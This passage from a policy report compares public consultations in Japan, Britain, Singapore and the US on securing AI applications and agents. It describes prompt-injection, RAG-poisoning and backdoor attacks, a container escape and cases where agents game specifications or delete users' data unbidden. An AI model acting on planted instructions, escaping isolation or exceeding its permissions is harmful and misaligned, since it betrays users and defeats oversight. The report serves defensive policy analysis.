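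The distinction matters in practice because investigators need to find the planted text and the person who sent it after an injection, but need to examine the agent and the limits around it after an uninstructed action. A theft by prompt injection can still qualify as a cybersecurity incident under US law, so the footnote does not remove existing reporting duties.

Investigators may not know the cause until they have found what the agent read. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes, who co-founded a security company, has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism has some merit for ordinary deployers. A clerk whose confidential thread has leaked needs help before anyone has classified the incident. Deployers could sensibly start the same emergency response in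 both cases and classify the incident later.

Much of the agencies' advice would apply to that response. They recommend building ways to stop an agent quickly and rehearsing their use. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the later stages. Operators can plant decoys that reveal when an agent goes outside its permitted area. They should preserve the evidence needed for an investigation and check that the logs, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting the agent. They should also meet any legal reporting duties and voluntarily share information about control incidents with the government. The UK code also calls for companies to prepare and test incident and recovery plans.

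No published experiments have tested these practices. A successful shutdown stops an agent from taking more actions, but there is little evidence on how quickly companies detect incidents or how often they miss a second affected system. NIST's workshop identified missed systems as a problem because an agent can use several connected services, so isolating one computer may not be enough.

After the workshop, NIST set out its plans in Internal Report 8621. It intends to adapt its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61, perhaps with one part for cyberattacks on AI systems and another for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. The guide could then cover both prompt injection and actions an AI system takes without instruction, but MeriTalk reports that the plans have no deadlines.

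The company would first revoke its agent's access to email, calendars and the finance folder, not just close the chat window. Staff would then need to remove the planted text from the mailbox, the document store and any saved memory, or the agent could read it again after restarting. If an outside vendor runs the agent, the company may need that vendor's records to do this. The NIST workshop called for contracts that specify when vendors must report an incident and what each party must do.

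## Comments on draft guidance in Japan, Britain and Singapore

Japan's ministry published a draft of its guideline for public comment before finalising it. Fourteen organisations and 38 individuals sent comments between 26 December 2025 and 29 January 2026. In its published record, the ministry splits the comments into 134 numbered points and replies to all but one, which the commenter asked it not to publish.

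The ministry changed the text in response to 14 of the 134 points: ten of the 84 made by organisations and four of the 50 made by individuals. It added footnotes, reworded passages and corrected a diagram, but did not widen the guideline's scope or make any measure compulsory.

### What the ministry changed

Some points led to the same change, so there were 12 changes in all. These are the nine with the most bearing on security:

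| Who asked | What they wanted | What the ministry did |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu and Salesforce | A warning about poisoned documents in RAG | Added a footnote that such attacks are possible |
| PwC | Human error listed as a main threat | Added a footnote about it |
| PwC | Help in judging how likely an attack is | Gave outside connections and the type of user as factors |
| An individual | No wording that companies could use to refuse disclosure in a copyright dispute | Replaced "disclose" with "output" |
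| Cisco | A requirement that providers keep testing their own protections | Added a footnote calling such tests important |
| PwC | Less encouragement to store secrets in environment variables | Listed key management services first and added a warning |
| NACS, a consumer association, and an individual | Opposite changes to the advice on confirmation boxes | Tied the advice to how much an action affects the user |
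| Fujitsu | OWASP among the recommended sources | Added it |
| An individual | A different name for guardrail models than "LLM as a Judge" | Deleted the term |

Fujitsu described documents stuffed with keywords so that they always rank near the top of search results, and linked to its own laboratory's work on the problem. Salesforce asked only for a warning. The resulting footnote is one sentence long and includes no countermeasure, which is very little for an attack that often succeeds in experiments. But readers can learn from it that data poisoning can happen outside training.

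PwC pointed out that a provider can estimate the damage from an attack, for example from the number of users affected, but has little information for estimating its likelihood. The new wording helps providers estimate likelihood. The clerk's chatbot at first had known users and no outside connections, so an attack was less likely than after the company connected it to email.

The individual who objected to "disclose" was worried about copyright. The draft's examples of improper output included text from the document store that "should not be disclosed". If a company had copied someone's work into its store, the copyright owner might need to see the stored text to prove the copying, and the company could cite the guideline as a reason to refuse. The word "output" limits this part of the guideline to what the application may produce in an answer.

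The two comments on confirmation boxes disagreed. NACS wanted the ministry to recommend the boxes more strongly, especially before an application sends information out. The individual warned that people who see too many requests stop checking them. Anthropic's experiment supports this warning, since testers rejected a dangerous command less often after approving many others. In its new sentence, the ministry recommends asking for approval after considering how seriously the action could affect the user. This is sensible, but it leaves the company to decide what counts as serious.

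Some replies clarified the guideline without changing it. Toshiba asked whether a company must take the recommended measures to keep legal protection for its trade secrets. The ministry answered that the measures are not required and are only one factor in showing that a company managed its information as secret. A company therefore cannot rely on the guideline alone to win a trade secret case, but it does not automatically lose if it chose other measures.

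Toshiba also asked for the expected benefit, side effects and supporting evidence for each measure. The ministry replied that it had noted side effects where possible and that a report by its expert subcommittee cites some of the background literature. A company choosing between a filter and tighter permissions still cannot learn from the guideline how much either would reduce its risk.

### The argument over agents

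Cisco made the most detailed case for including agents. It argued that the draft contradicted itself by describing agents as a source of new threats and then excluding them. The draft's diagram already had an orchestrator connected to outside systems. Cisco said the ministry could cover agents without redrawing the diagram by assuming a loop that feeds the results of each action back to the orchestrator.

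Palo Alto Networks argued that businesses were already using agents and that OWASP had published a list of their main risks. The company wanted the next edition to cover controls such as a separate identity for each agent, limits on its tools and monitoring of its behaviour. Fujitsu would have accepted a few basic precautions as reference material. One individual wanted the ministry to stop the use of agents until the law was updated.

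PwC wanted the guideline to explain that when one agent passes a request to another, the original user's permissions must go with it. Suppose the clerk's agent asks a second agent to look up a salary. If the second agent checks only the first agent's permissions, the clerk may receive a figure she has no right to see.

The ministry repeated that agents are changing too fast for a stable list of threats and countermeasures. It also rejected the argument that an orchestrator is already an agent. In its glossary, an orchestrator manages a workflow according to a predefined plan, while an agent decides and acts autonomously to reach a goal.

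That distinction matters for security because an attacker can do less if planted text cannot change the plan. But the speed of change is a weak reason to leave out precautions that do not depend on the latest technology, and Fujitsu's short list would probably have remained useful. The ministry already recommends least privilege for orchestrators, and this precaution is at least as important for an agent that can send email.

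### Why the guideline concentrates on two attacks

Several companies asked why the ministry had concentrated on prompt injection and denial of service. LAC, a Japanese security company, said that anyone implementing the measures needs to know why the ministry chose these attacks. Fujitsu suggested using STRIDE, an established framework for classifying threats, to make the selection more systematic. Cisco agreed that both attacks were likely but argued that many others were just as likely and as easy to carry out.

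The ministry told LAC, Fujitsu and several others that both attacks are relatively likely, because an attacker can carry them out by entering a prompt, and that they can do a lot of damage. Its reply to Cisco only pointed to a footnote on jailbreaks and prompt injection, and did not address the choice of attacks. The ministry's reason is convincing for direct prompt injection but less so for indirect injection, where the attacker first has to get text into a document or web page that the application will read. Retrieval poisoning requires the same access, but the ministry covered it only in a footnote.

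The ministry did not support its answer with incident figures, and few reliable ones exist. Its choice of two attacks is therefore best read as a judgement about which attacks are easy to carry out.

### Artists who alter their own images

The draft's short entry on data poisoning drew the largest group of comments from individuals. Some artists alter their pictures before posting them online, using free University of Chicago tools such as Glaze and Nightshade. The changes are meant to mislead models trained on the pictures. The artists feared that the guideline would class this self-defence as an attack.

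One professional illustrator wrote that being copied by AI seriously harms an artist's reputation and work. Others argued that an altered picture does not break into anyone's computer and causes no trouble unless a company trains on it without permission. One compared the AI companies to a burglar who complains about the locks. Another compared the alteration to copy protection on a DVD and cited a Japanese government study group that had called the technology useful.

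Another commenter extended the argument to text. Some crawlers ignore requests to stay away from a website, so bloggers hide prompt injections in their pages to deter them. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of instructions that seemed intended to stop AI systems from reusing text or personal information, so the practice is common.

The ministry gave the same reply to 14 points on this subject, saying that it had described the general nature of attacks and that the guideline did not determine whether any particular act was an attack. It told one commenter that the guideline creates no penalties. The ministry did not add the distinction the artists wanted.

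The main question is whether the definition of data poisoning should include the owner's purpose and consent. In another reply, the ministry defined it as tampering with a model's training data so that the model produces improper output. That definition includes neither purpose nor consent, so an altered drawing could meet it even if a developer collected the drawing without asking.

The ministry's definition makes practical sense, because a developer has to find data that would damage its model regardless of who altered the data or why. But "attack" implies wrongdoing, and a company could quote the guideline against an artist even though the guideline has no legal force. The ministry could have reduced that risk by adding its reply to the guideline as a footnote, as it did for several technical points.

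As a remedy, one individual proposed that developers make agreements with data owners and obtain copies guaranteed to be unaltered. This would also improve security, because artists would have less reason to alter their work and developers would know where more of their data came from. The ministry replied that a footnote already covered checking the reliability of training data. Agreements for the amount of data that large models need would be expensive, but they are more practical for the smaller collections that companies use to adapt a model.

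### Consumers, advertisers and the same logs

NACS argued that consumers cannot see how an AI system works or recognise when someone has manipulated its answers. It therefore asked that every developer and provider take a minimum set of measures, and that the government consider requiring them by law. It wanted stricter protection in public services, medicine and finance, with safeguards switched on by default.

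NACS also asked that consumers be able to download their own conversations, that providers warn consumers about serious flaws in the underlying model, and that developers give providers security information in a standard format, like the safety sheets that accompany chemicals. The ministry either noted these requests or replied that they fell outside the guideline's purpose or intended readership. The only change NACS obtained was the one on confirmation boxes.

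In its written opinion, *意見書* (2026), the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, feared that filters designed for security would block the metaphors and unusual wording that advertisers use. It described a trial of a harassment detector that flagged every legitimate exchange about a company's own content. It asked for filters that companies could adjust to their work.

One trial does not show how often this happens, but false alarms are a serious problem whenever attacks are rare. A compulsory filter with a fixed threshold could make some applications unusable. NACS's proposal would work better if it required companies to prevent a particular harm, such as showing one customer's records to another, and let them choose how.

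The groups also differed on logs. The association warned that keeping every log could expose employees' unpublished ideas and sensitive questions, and that staff who felt watched might stop using the system. NACS wanted providers to keep logs so that consumers could prove what a chatbot had said, which could decide a case like Jake Moffatt's.

NACS accepted that logs can contain personal data and asked for rules on how long to keep them and who may read them. The association was mainly concerned about employees, whereas NACS was concerned about the public. A company could address both concerns by keeping customer conversations long enough to settle complaints and deleting most staff conversations sooner, although it would have less evidence if it discovered an attack on its internal chatbot late. The ministry pointed the association to its existing footnote on logs, which sets no retention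 periods.

The association also asked for stricter wording: it wanted the ministry to call reliable training data indispensable, where the draft said only that checking it may be important in some cases. Another question was whether an advertising agency could separate its clients' confidential files with tags or needed physically separate stores. The ministry declined to specify, correctly saying that the answer depends on the system, but an example for each level of confidentiality would have helped.

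### Britain's call for views

Britain consulted on its draft code from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of those who answered the main question supported a voluntary code followed by an international standard. Support for the code's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

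Respondents disagreed more about the details:

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code define the right groups to carry it out? | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| Is it detailed enough to improve security? | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Should it include other principles or provisions? | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Many respondents objected to the term "data controller" because it already has a meaning in data protection law. DSIT replaced it with "data custodian". It also added a 13th principle, on what to do when a model is retired or transferred to a new owner.

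DSIT responded to requests for more detail with a separate implementation guide. It refused to put the extra detail in the code itself because it did not want the code to be too prescriptive. It also wrote that a majority had found the existing detail sufficient. That was the most common answer, but only 45% gave it.

DSIT also refused to make the requirements compulsory, citing the strong support for its approach. The 80% is weak evidence against compulsory requirements, because the main question did not ask people to choose between a voluntary code and a law. On a later, more relevant question, 64% accepted DSIT's analysis of the alternatives and 20% did not. The critics who explained their answer often supported compulsory requirements.

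The British changes went further than Japan's. Some respondents objected that there was no internationally agreed framework for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. DSIT cut its detailed rules back to a requirement for security testing by independent testers. It also rewrote a provision after respondents asked for a log of changes to system prompts. In Japan, PwC similarly asked for version control, review and a way to reverse changes to prompts and guardrails. The ministry replied only with its standard description of the guideline's scope.

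### Who sends comments

Respondents to a public consultation are not a random sample, so percentages like DSIT's describe only the people who responded. Suppose 90,000 people are content with a draft and 10,000 object to it. If 1% of those who are content and 10% of those who object write in, the government receives 900 favourable comments and 1,000 unfavourable ones. A reader who treated these comments as a poll would conclude that 53% of people opposed the draft, when only 10% did.

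The bias can go in either direction, and a single response can represent one person or hundreds of companies. techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. DSIT's 80% is a share of responses, so it doesn't measure what share of companies wanted the code.

Even fewer people answered in writing, between 27 and 65 per question. DSIT called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of those who answered a question in writing mentioned it, so five people could be enough. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected financial or other effects, but very few supplied figures.

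In Japan, the Japan Association of New Economy and the internet company Rakuten submitted three pairs of almost identical comments. Hiroshi Mikitani heads the association and founded Rakuten, so each pair may be one opinion counted twice. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks both recommended their own frameworks, and Cisco's is built into a product it sells. Their technical arguments may still be right, but agreement among security vendors does not show how much protection companies need.

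The rules also affected who took part. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *意見公募要領* (2025), the instructions for commenters, required comments in Japanese and warned that the ministry might disregard comments on other subjects. One individual complained that the online form's checkbox failed in two browsers before working in a third, but nobody knows how many people gave up on commenting.

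A consultation is much better for finding mistakes than for measuring opinion. One person was enough to identify the problem with "disclose", and more people raising the same objection would not have made it more correct. But someone still has to test any comment claiming that a filter works or that it blocks too much.

### Singapore's consultations on agents

Singapore wrote guidance on agents while Japan was leaving them out of its guidance. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) consulted on a draft addendum to its AI security guidelines from 22 October to 31 December 2025. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement dated 17 June, describes how the addendum helps companies map an agent's workflow, find where an attacker could interfere and choose controls. The worked examples include coding assistants and systems that register new clients or detect fraud.

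The announcement does not give the number of responses or CSA's replies to them. Some organisations published their own submissions. CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2025) strongly supports basing controls on the risks and capabilities of each agent. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in guidance that encourages companies to assess and control their agents. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore also submitted a *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025).

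These submissions cannot show what CSA changed or who disagreed with it. A reader could find the changes by comparing the draft with the final addendum, but would have to guess which comments caused them, because there are no replies from CSA. Japan's record is much more useful here because it includes the ministry's replies, even where they are only polite refusals.

Another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a voluntary framework for managing agents in January 2026 before asking for feedback and case studies. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that IMDA has since updated it. Publishing first is one way to address the Japanese ministry's concern that advice on agents would soon go out of date, because companies can use the framework now and their experience can improve the next version. But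 a company may build its controls around advice that the agency later withdraws.

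## Comments to the United States government on securing AI agents

Japan, Britain and Singapore each published a draft and asked for comments on it, whereas the United States began by asking questions. On 8 January 2026, NIST's AI centre, then still named CAISI, published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* under docket NIST-2025-0035. The public had until 9 March to respond. NIST (2026) said the answers would inform its work on voluntary guidelines.

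### Three classes of risk and 24 questions

The request leaves aside ordinary software faults, such as a weak login check, and concentrates on risks that arise because an agent contains a model. It divides them into three classes, shown here with examples from the company's agent:

| Class of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacks through the data a model learns from or reads | A supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the clerk's messages |
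| Backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model | The model sends out supplier records whenever a certain phrase appears |
| Harm from a model that nobody has tampered with | The clerk asks for fewer unread emails, and the agent deletes them |

Deleting the emails is an example of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal but not its purpose. Specification gaming needs no attacker, so including it makes the request broader than the Japanese guideline's list of attacks.

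The request contains 24 questions in five groups: threats, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, ways to limit and monitor the environments where agents act, and wider matters such as research and other countries' approaches. CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for people with little time. One of the nine is about how far companies can already undo an agent's unwanted actions. None is directly about the cost of security, although one covers what discourages companies from adopting existing guidelines.

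CAISI wanted information about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It also excluded chatbots and RAG systems that do not act autonomously, unless a comment connected them to agent security.

The Japanese guideline divides the subject at almost the same line as the American request for information, but covers the other half. The clerk's chatbot falls under the guideline until the company connects it to email, and under the American request afterwards. The Japanese ministry had thought AI agents too unsettled a subject for a guideline, but a request for information can still cover them.

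The line is less useful for data theft, because an application can cause a serious data leak without making any lasting change. EchoLeak, for example, took data through a version of Copilot that could not send email. An agent that searches a document store also has all the weaknesses of RAG, so a company with such an agent needs advice from both sides of the line.

### Counting the responses

Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, found over 80 substantive comments and linked to 72 of them. They do not explain what made a comment substantive. Their links omit at least three filings:

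- Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI.
- Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), in *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, wrote for an association of more than 270 computing research organisations.
- Two industry coalitions sent comments that appear in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

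The docket itself is much larger and may contain more than 500 submissions. The request is document 0001, and the highest number among Wallsten and Lam's links is 0535, though some numbers may not correspond to separate published comments. A commonly repeated figure of more than 600 refers to a different NIST consultation, on agent identity, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

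Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, PwC and Salesforce commented in both Japan and the United States. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks had asked the Japanese ministry to cover agents, and the US consultation was almost entirely about them.

CAISI asked for concrete examples and case studies but warned that it would post every relevant comment without redaction. A company that had lost data through an agent therefore had good reason to leave the incident out. The filings are better evidence of what organisations recommend than of how often attacks succeed.

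### New threats and existing frameworks

Most filers described agents as fundamentally different from chatbots and ordinary software. According to Wallsten and Lam, the filers cited agents' combination of unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and long series of actions at machine speed. Yet the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, all wanted additions for agents instead of a separate framework.

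These positions are compatible if the old controls still work but leave gaps. NIST's catalogue already includes a control for limiting which files an account can open. A new control for agents could add to it by restricting what an agent may do after it has read a stranger's email, which is the kind of rule CaMeL enforces.

Extending a framework also suits organisations that already follow it. Amazon and Microsoft have large compliance departments that know NIST's catalogue well. A five-person developer may be reading it for the first time, which is a reason to write additions that make sense on their own. A second framework, however, would give that developer even more to read.

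The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-supported non-profit that works with AI companies, was more doubtful about conventional controls. It argued that they can govern an agent's tools and surroundings but were not designed for risks in the model and the software immediately around it. Its letter lists four main concerns: harmful actions, leaks of sensitive data, tampering with models and unsafe configuration. Unsafe configuration, such as giving an agent access without proper login checks, is largely a familiar problem, but prompt injection can turn it into a much larger breach.

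### How much to rely on rules outside the model

Wallsten and Lam report broad agreement that indirect prompt injection is the main threat and that a model's own resistance is not enough. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, cited adaptive attacks that beat defences more than 90% of the time. Wallsten and Lam also report that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike want at least one deterministic control outside the model.

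The Forum's letter is milder. It recommends combining deterministic controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses" and sets no minimum. It also mentions trained resistance and guardrails as part of developers' promising work.

The difference would matter if NIST wrote a test for products. Suppose a vendor protects its email agent with a well-trained model and a guardrail model, both of which can make mistakes. The product would fail a test that required a fixed rule for sensitive actions, such as sending mail only to addresses on file, though it might pass one that required only a sensible combination of defences. The experiments support a fixed rule for actions like payments, but they also show that strict designs can prevent a lot of useful work.

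*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Perplexity's filing into a paper. It draws on the company's experience with agents serving millions of users and thousands of businesses. That experience makes the advice worth reading, but it does not show that the company's products are safe. LayerX later tricked six browsers, including Perplexity's, into sending out passwords.

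### An identity for each agent

An agent that uses a clerk's login leaves records that look like the clerk's own. If several agents share one password, an investigator cannot tell which of them acted, and the company cannot cut off one without stopping the others.

Many filers therefore wanted each agent to have its own identity and credentials. Okta called for "first-class digital identities", and the telecoms company Ericsson compared agents to new insiders, whom a company should check at every step. According to Wallsten and Lam, these filers agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but do not yet cover agents adequately.

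An identity is useful only if the application also limits what the agent may do with it. One simple rule would let the agent do only what the user, the agent and the current task all allow:

$$P=P_{\text{user}}\cap P_{\text{agent}}\cap P_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose the clerk may open invoices, contracts and her own payslip, while the agent may open invoices, contracts and the staff calendar. Both may open invoices and contracts. To find an unpaid invoice, the agent gets access only to invoices, and the company can withdraw that access when the task ends. The rule also addresses the problem PwC raised in Japan, because a second agent that receives the clerk's request would still be bound by the clerk's permissions.

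But the agent could still misuse the permission it has. A planted instruction might make it send an invoice to the wrong supplier, and the log would correctly identify the agent that did it. Consensys, which makes the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, comes close to this point in *AI agents are handling real money*. It describes agents as software with delegated authority and calls abuse of that authority the key risk.

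The technology is also unfinished. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which publishes widely used login standards, warned that agents and their users expect finer control than most identity systems provide today. The Foundation is partly arguing for its own work, since its standards could fill that gap, but its description of the gap is unusually frank.

NIST had already started a separate project on the subject. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration of how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. In August, after reading the comments on that paper, NIST observed that many of the problems had affected identity systems for decades.

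*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October and set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have an identity distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. Its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST considers guardrails insufficient on their own and expects that a company will need to combine several of the principles to stop a confused deputy.

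### Recommendations that match a product

Several companies recommended measures close to their own business. The requests in this table come from Wallsten and Lam's summary:

| Filer | What it asked for | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Distinct identities for agents | Identity management |
| GoDaddy | A directory of agents tied to internet domain names | Domain names |
| Elastic | A monitoring centre that isolates suspicious agents and reverses their actions | Security monitoring software |
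| Docusign | Human checkpoints, for example before a $1 million contract renewal | Electronic signatures and contract software |
| Cognition | Virtual machines to isolate agents | Coding agents |

A company may recommend what it sells because it knows the problem well, so its commercial interest does not prove the advice wrong. Support from people with nothing to sell helps in judging such advice. Giving agents identities has that support, since NIST reached a similar conclusion. GoDaddy's directory is one of several possible ways to provide those identities.

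Cognition argues that virtual machines isolate agents better than containers do. Programs in separate containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that finds a flaw in it could break out and reach other customers' programs. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so the agent would also have to escape from the software that simulates the machine. Virtual machines use more memory and computing time than containers.

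This makes sense for a coding agent, which constantly runs new and possibly hostile programs. It would help the clerk much less, because the clerk's agent could still forward a confidential thread through the mail account the company gave it.

Docusign's checkpoint is sensible for a contract worth a million dollars. In their filings, Intuit and ServiceNow also wanted human control to increase with the stakes. Anthropic's experiment suggests that such checkpoints should be rare and give people something they can verify.

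### How reliable an agent should be

Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, far above what agents achieve today. An agent in that range fails at between one task in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

Long tasks make these targets harder to reach. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a 20-step task correctly only 98% of the time. To reach 99.9% for the whole task, it would need to get each step right about 99.995% of the time.

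Testing is expensive too. If a tester sees no failures in n independent tasks and wants 95% confidence that the agent's reliability is at least r, the number of tasks has to satisfy:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

For 99.9%, that means about 3,000 tasks without a failure. For 99.999%, it means about 300,000, and a single failure would raise the number needed. A developer could run that many short tasks in a simulation, but probably not many realistic emergencies at a power station.

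Even a perfect score would not show that an agent is secure, because an attacker looks for cases the test left out. A power company would need the Princeton standard for ordinary failures and separate tests in which people try to make the agent fail. The Frontier Model Forum also asked for work on reliability in high-stakes uses and for repeatable ways to measure reliability and resistance to prompt injection.

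### When an authorised agent does harm

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to tidy her calendar and it deletes all of next week's meetings. Nobody attacked the agent, and it had permission to delete meetings, but the company has still lost information it needed.

US law defines a cybersecurity incident partly as something that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority". Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that this definition, which NIST's incident guide SP 800-61 uses, does not fit harm caused by an authorised agent. They have a point, but the definition also covers violations of security policies and acceptable-use rules. It would therefore include an agent deleting meetings without approval if the company had a rule against that.

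In a May NIST presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) distinguished the roles AI can play in an incident, such as being the target of an attack or helping an attacker deceive people. The agencies' October practices cover another role. The National Law Review explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

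The deleted meetings might now count as a control incident, because nobody told the agent to delete them and NIST, NSA and CISA include breaches of implicit limits as well as written ones. But the action must also be significant, and the clerk's request was vague enough that the company could dispute what she had implied. The new term therefore resolves only part of the objection from Anthropic and Microsoft, since it remains unclear whether ordinary accidents are covered.

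The definition affects people who have never run an agent. Parnes counts roughly 30 cases that four leading developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and an intrusion looks the same to that party whether or not an attacker instructed the agent.

Parnes also criticises the October practices for omitting identity records, such as the access tokens an agent used, from their monitoring list. These records are worth keeping because other systems write them, so an agent cannot easily falsify them. NIST's principles on identity, published eleven days after the practices, call for a record that the agent cannot alter, but a company would have to combine the two documents itself.

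### Voluntary guidance and its costs

The trade associations wanted guidance to remain voluntary and flexible. The CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned against overly prescriptive or blanket regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information* took an openly free-market position. The Consumer Technology Association cited a forecast that agents would bring in $450 billion to $650 billion a year by 2030. The forecast is a reason to care about the industry, but it does not show which form of guidance would protect it best.

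NIST had not proposed binding rules, and few of the commenters in Wallsten and Lam's summary asked for any. The argument is about what happens to voluntary guidance after NIST publishes it.

Wallsten and Lam argue that a voluntary NIST standard is rarely voluntary in practice. A court may use it to decide whether a company was negligent, a government department may require it from suppliers, and an insurer may ask about it before selling cover. A company that ignores the standard may therefore lose contracts or pay more for insurance, even though it breaks no law. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) makes a similar argument about banks, whose supervisors often take NIST's frameworks into account.

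Neither source measures how often this happens, and Pillsbury has a commercial interest because it offers to help clients prepare comments. The mechanism is still plausible, and Japan's voluntary guideline may already have a similar effect in trade secret cases. The effect can be useful because it gives companies a reason to adopt good controls without a new law. It is harmful mainly when the standard is wrong or fits only some companies.

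Small developers are the most likely to suffer from compliance costs. If following a standard takes $200,000 of work, that is 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $2 million and 0.01% for one that earns $2 billion. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of a large cloud provider. Wallsten and Lam found that no other filer directly raised the effect on competition.

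They do not think large companies are about to set the rules for everyone. They note that filings came from model developers, cloud companies, identity vendors and others, and argue that no part of the market is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the result. But they give no market shares, and a long list of filers is weak evidence that none is dominant.

Their more convincing worry is that NIST might build its guidance around one company's way of identifying agents. Every competitor would then have to support that design, and its owner would start with an advantage. NIST could reduce this risk by specifying what an identity must do, such as expire after a task, and letting companies choose how. But agents from different companies might then be unable to recognise each other, a problem that a standard is partly meant to prevent.

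The filers also disagreed, usually implicitly, about who should pay. The Frontier Model Forum suggested that NIST invest in research on prompt injection. The Computing Community Consortium, which helped prepare the research association's response, wanted NIST to give industry incentives to build in security from the start. The Forum's proposal would put more of the cost on taxpayers, while incentives, depending on their design, could leave more of it with the companies that sell agents.

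According to Cybersecurity Dive, recommendations from banking groups, the software association BSA and the trade association TechNet included reference implementations, which are working examples that others can copy. These would help both large and small companies. NIST would bear the cost of designing each one once, and a small developer could then start from a tested example of an email agent with limited permissions instead of paying someone to interpret a catalogue of controls.

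### What NIST has published since

In May, NIST released its own account of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security worries are slowing adoption, and that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

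The identity project has gone furthest towards practical guidance. NIST plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a detailed practice guide. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten of its principles, so a company that wants to follow the principles today will have to build some of the missing parts itself or keep its agent away from tasks that need them.
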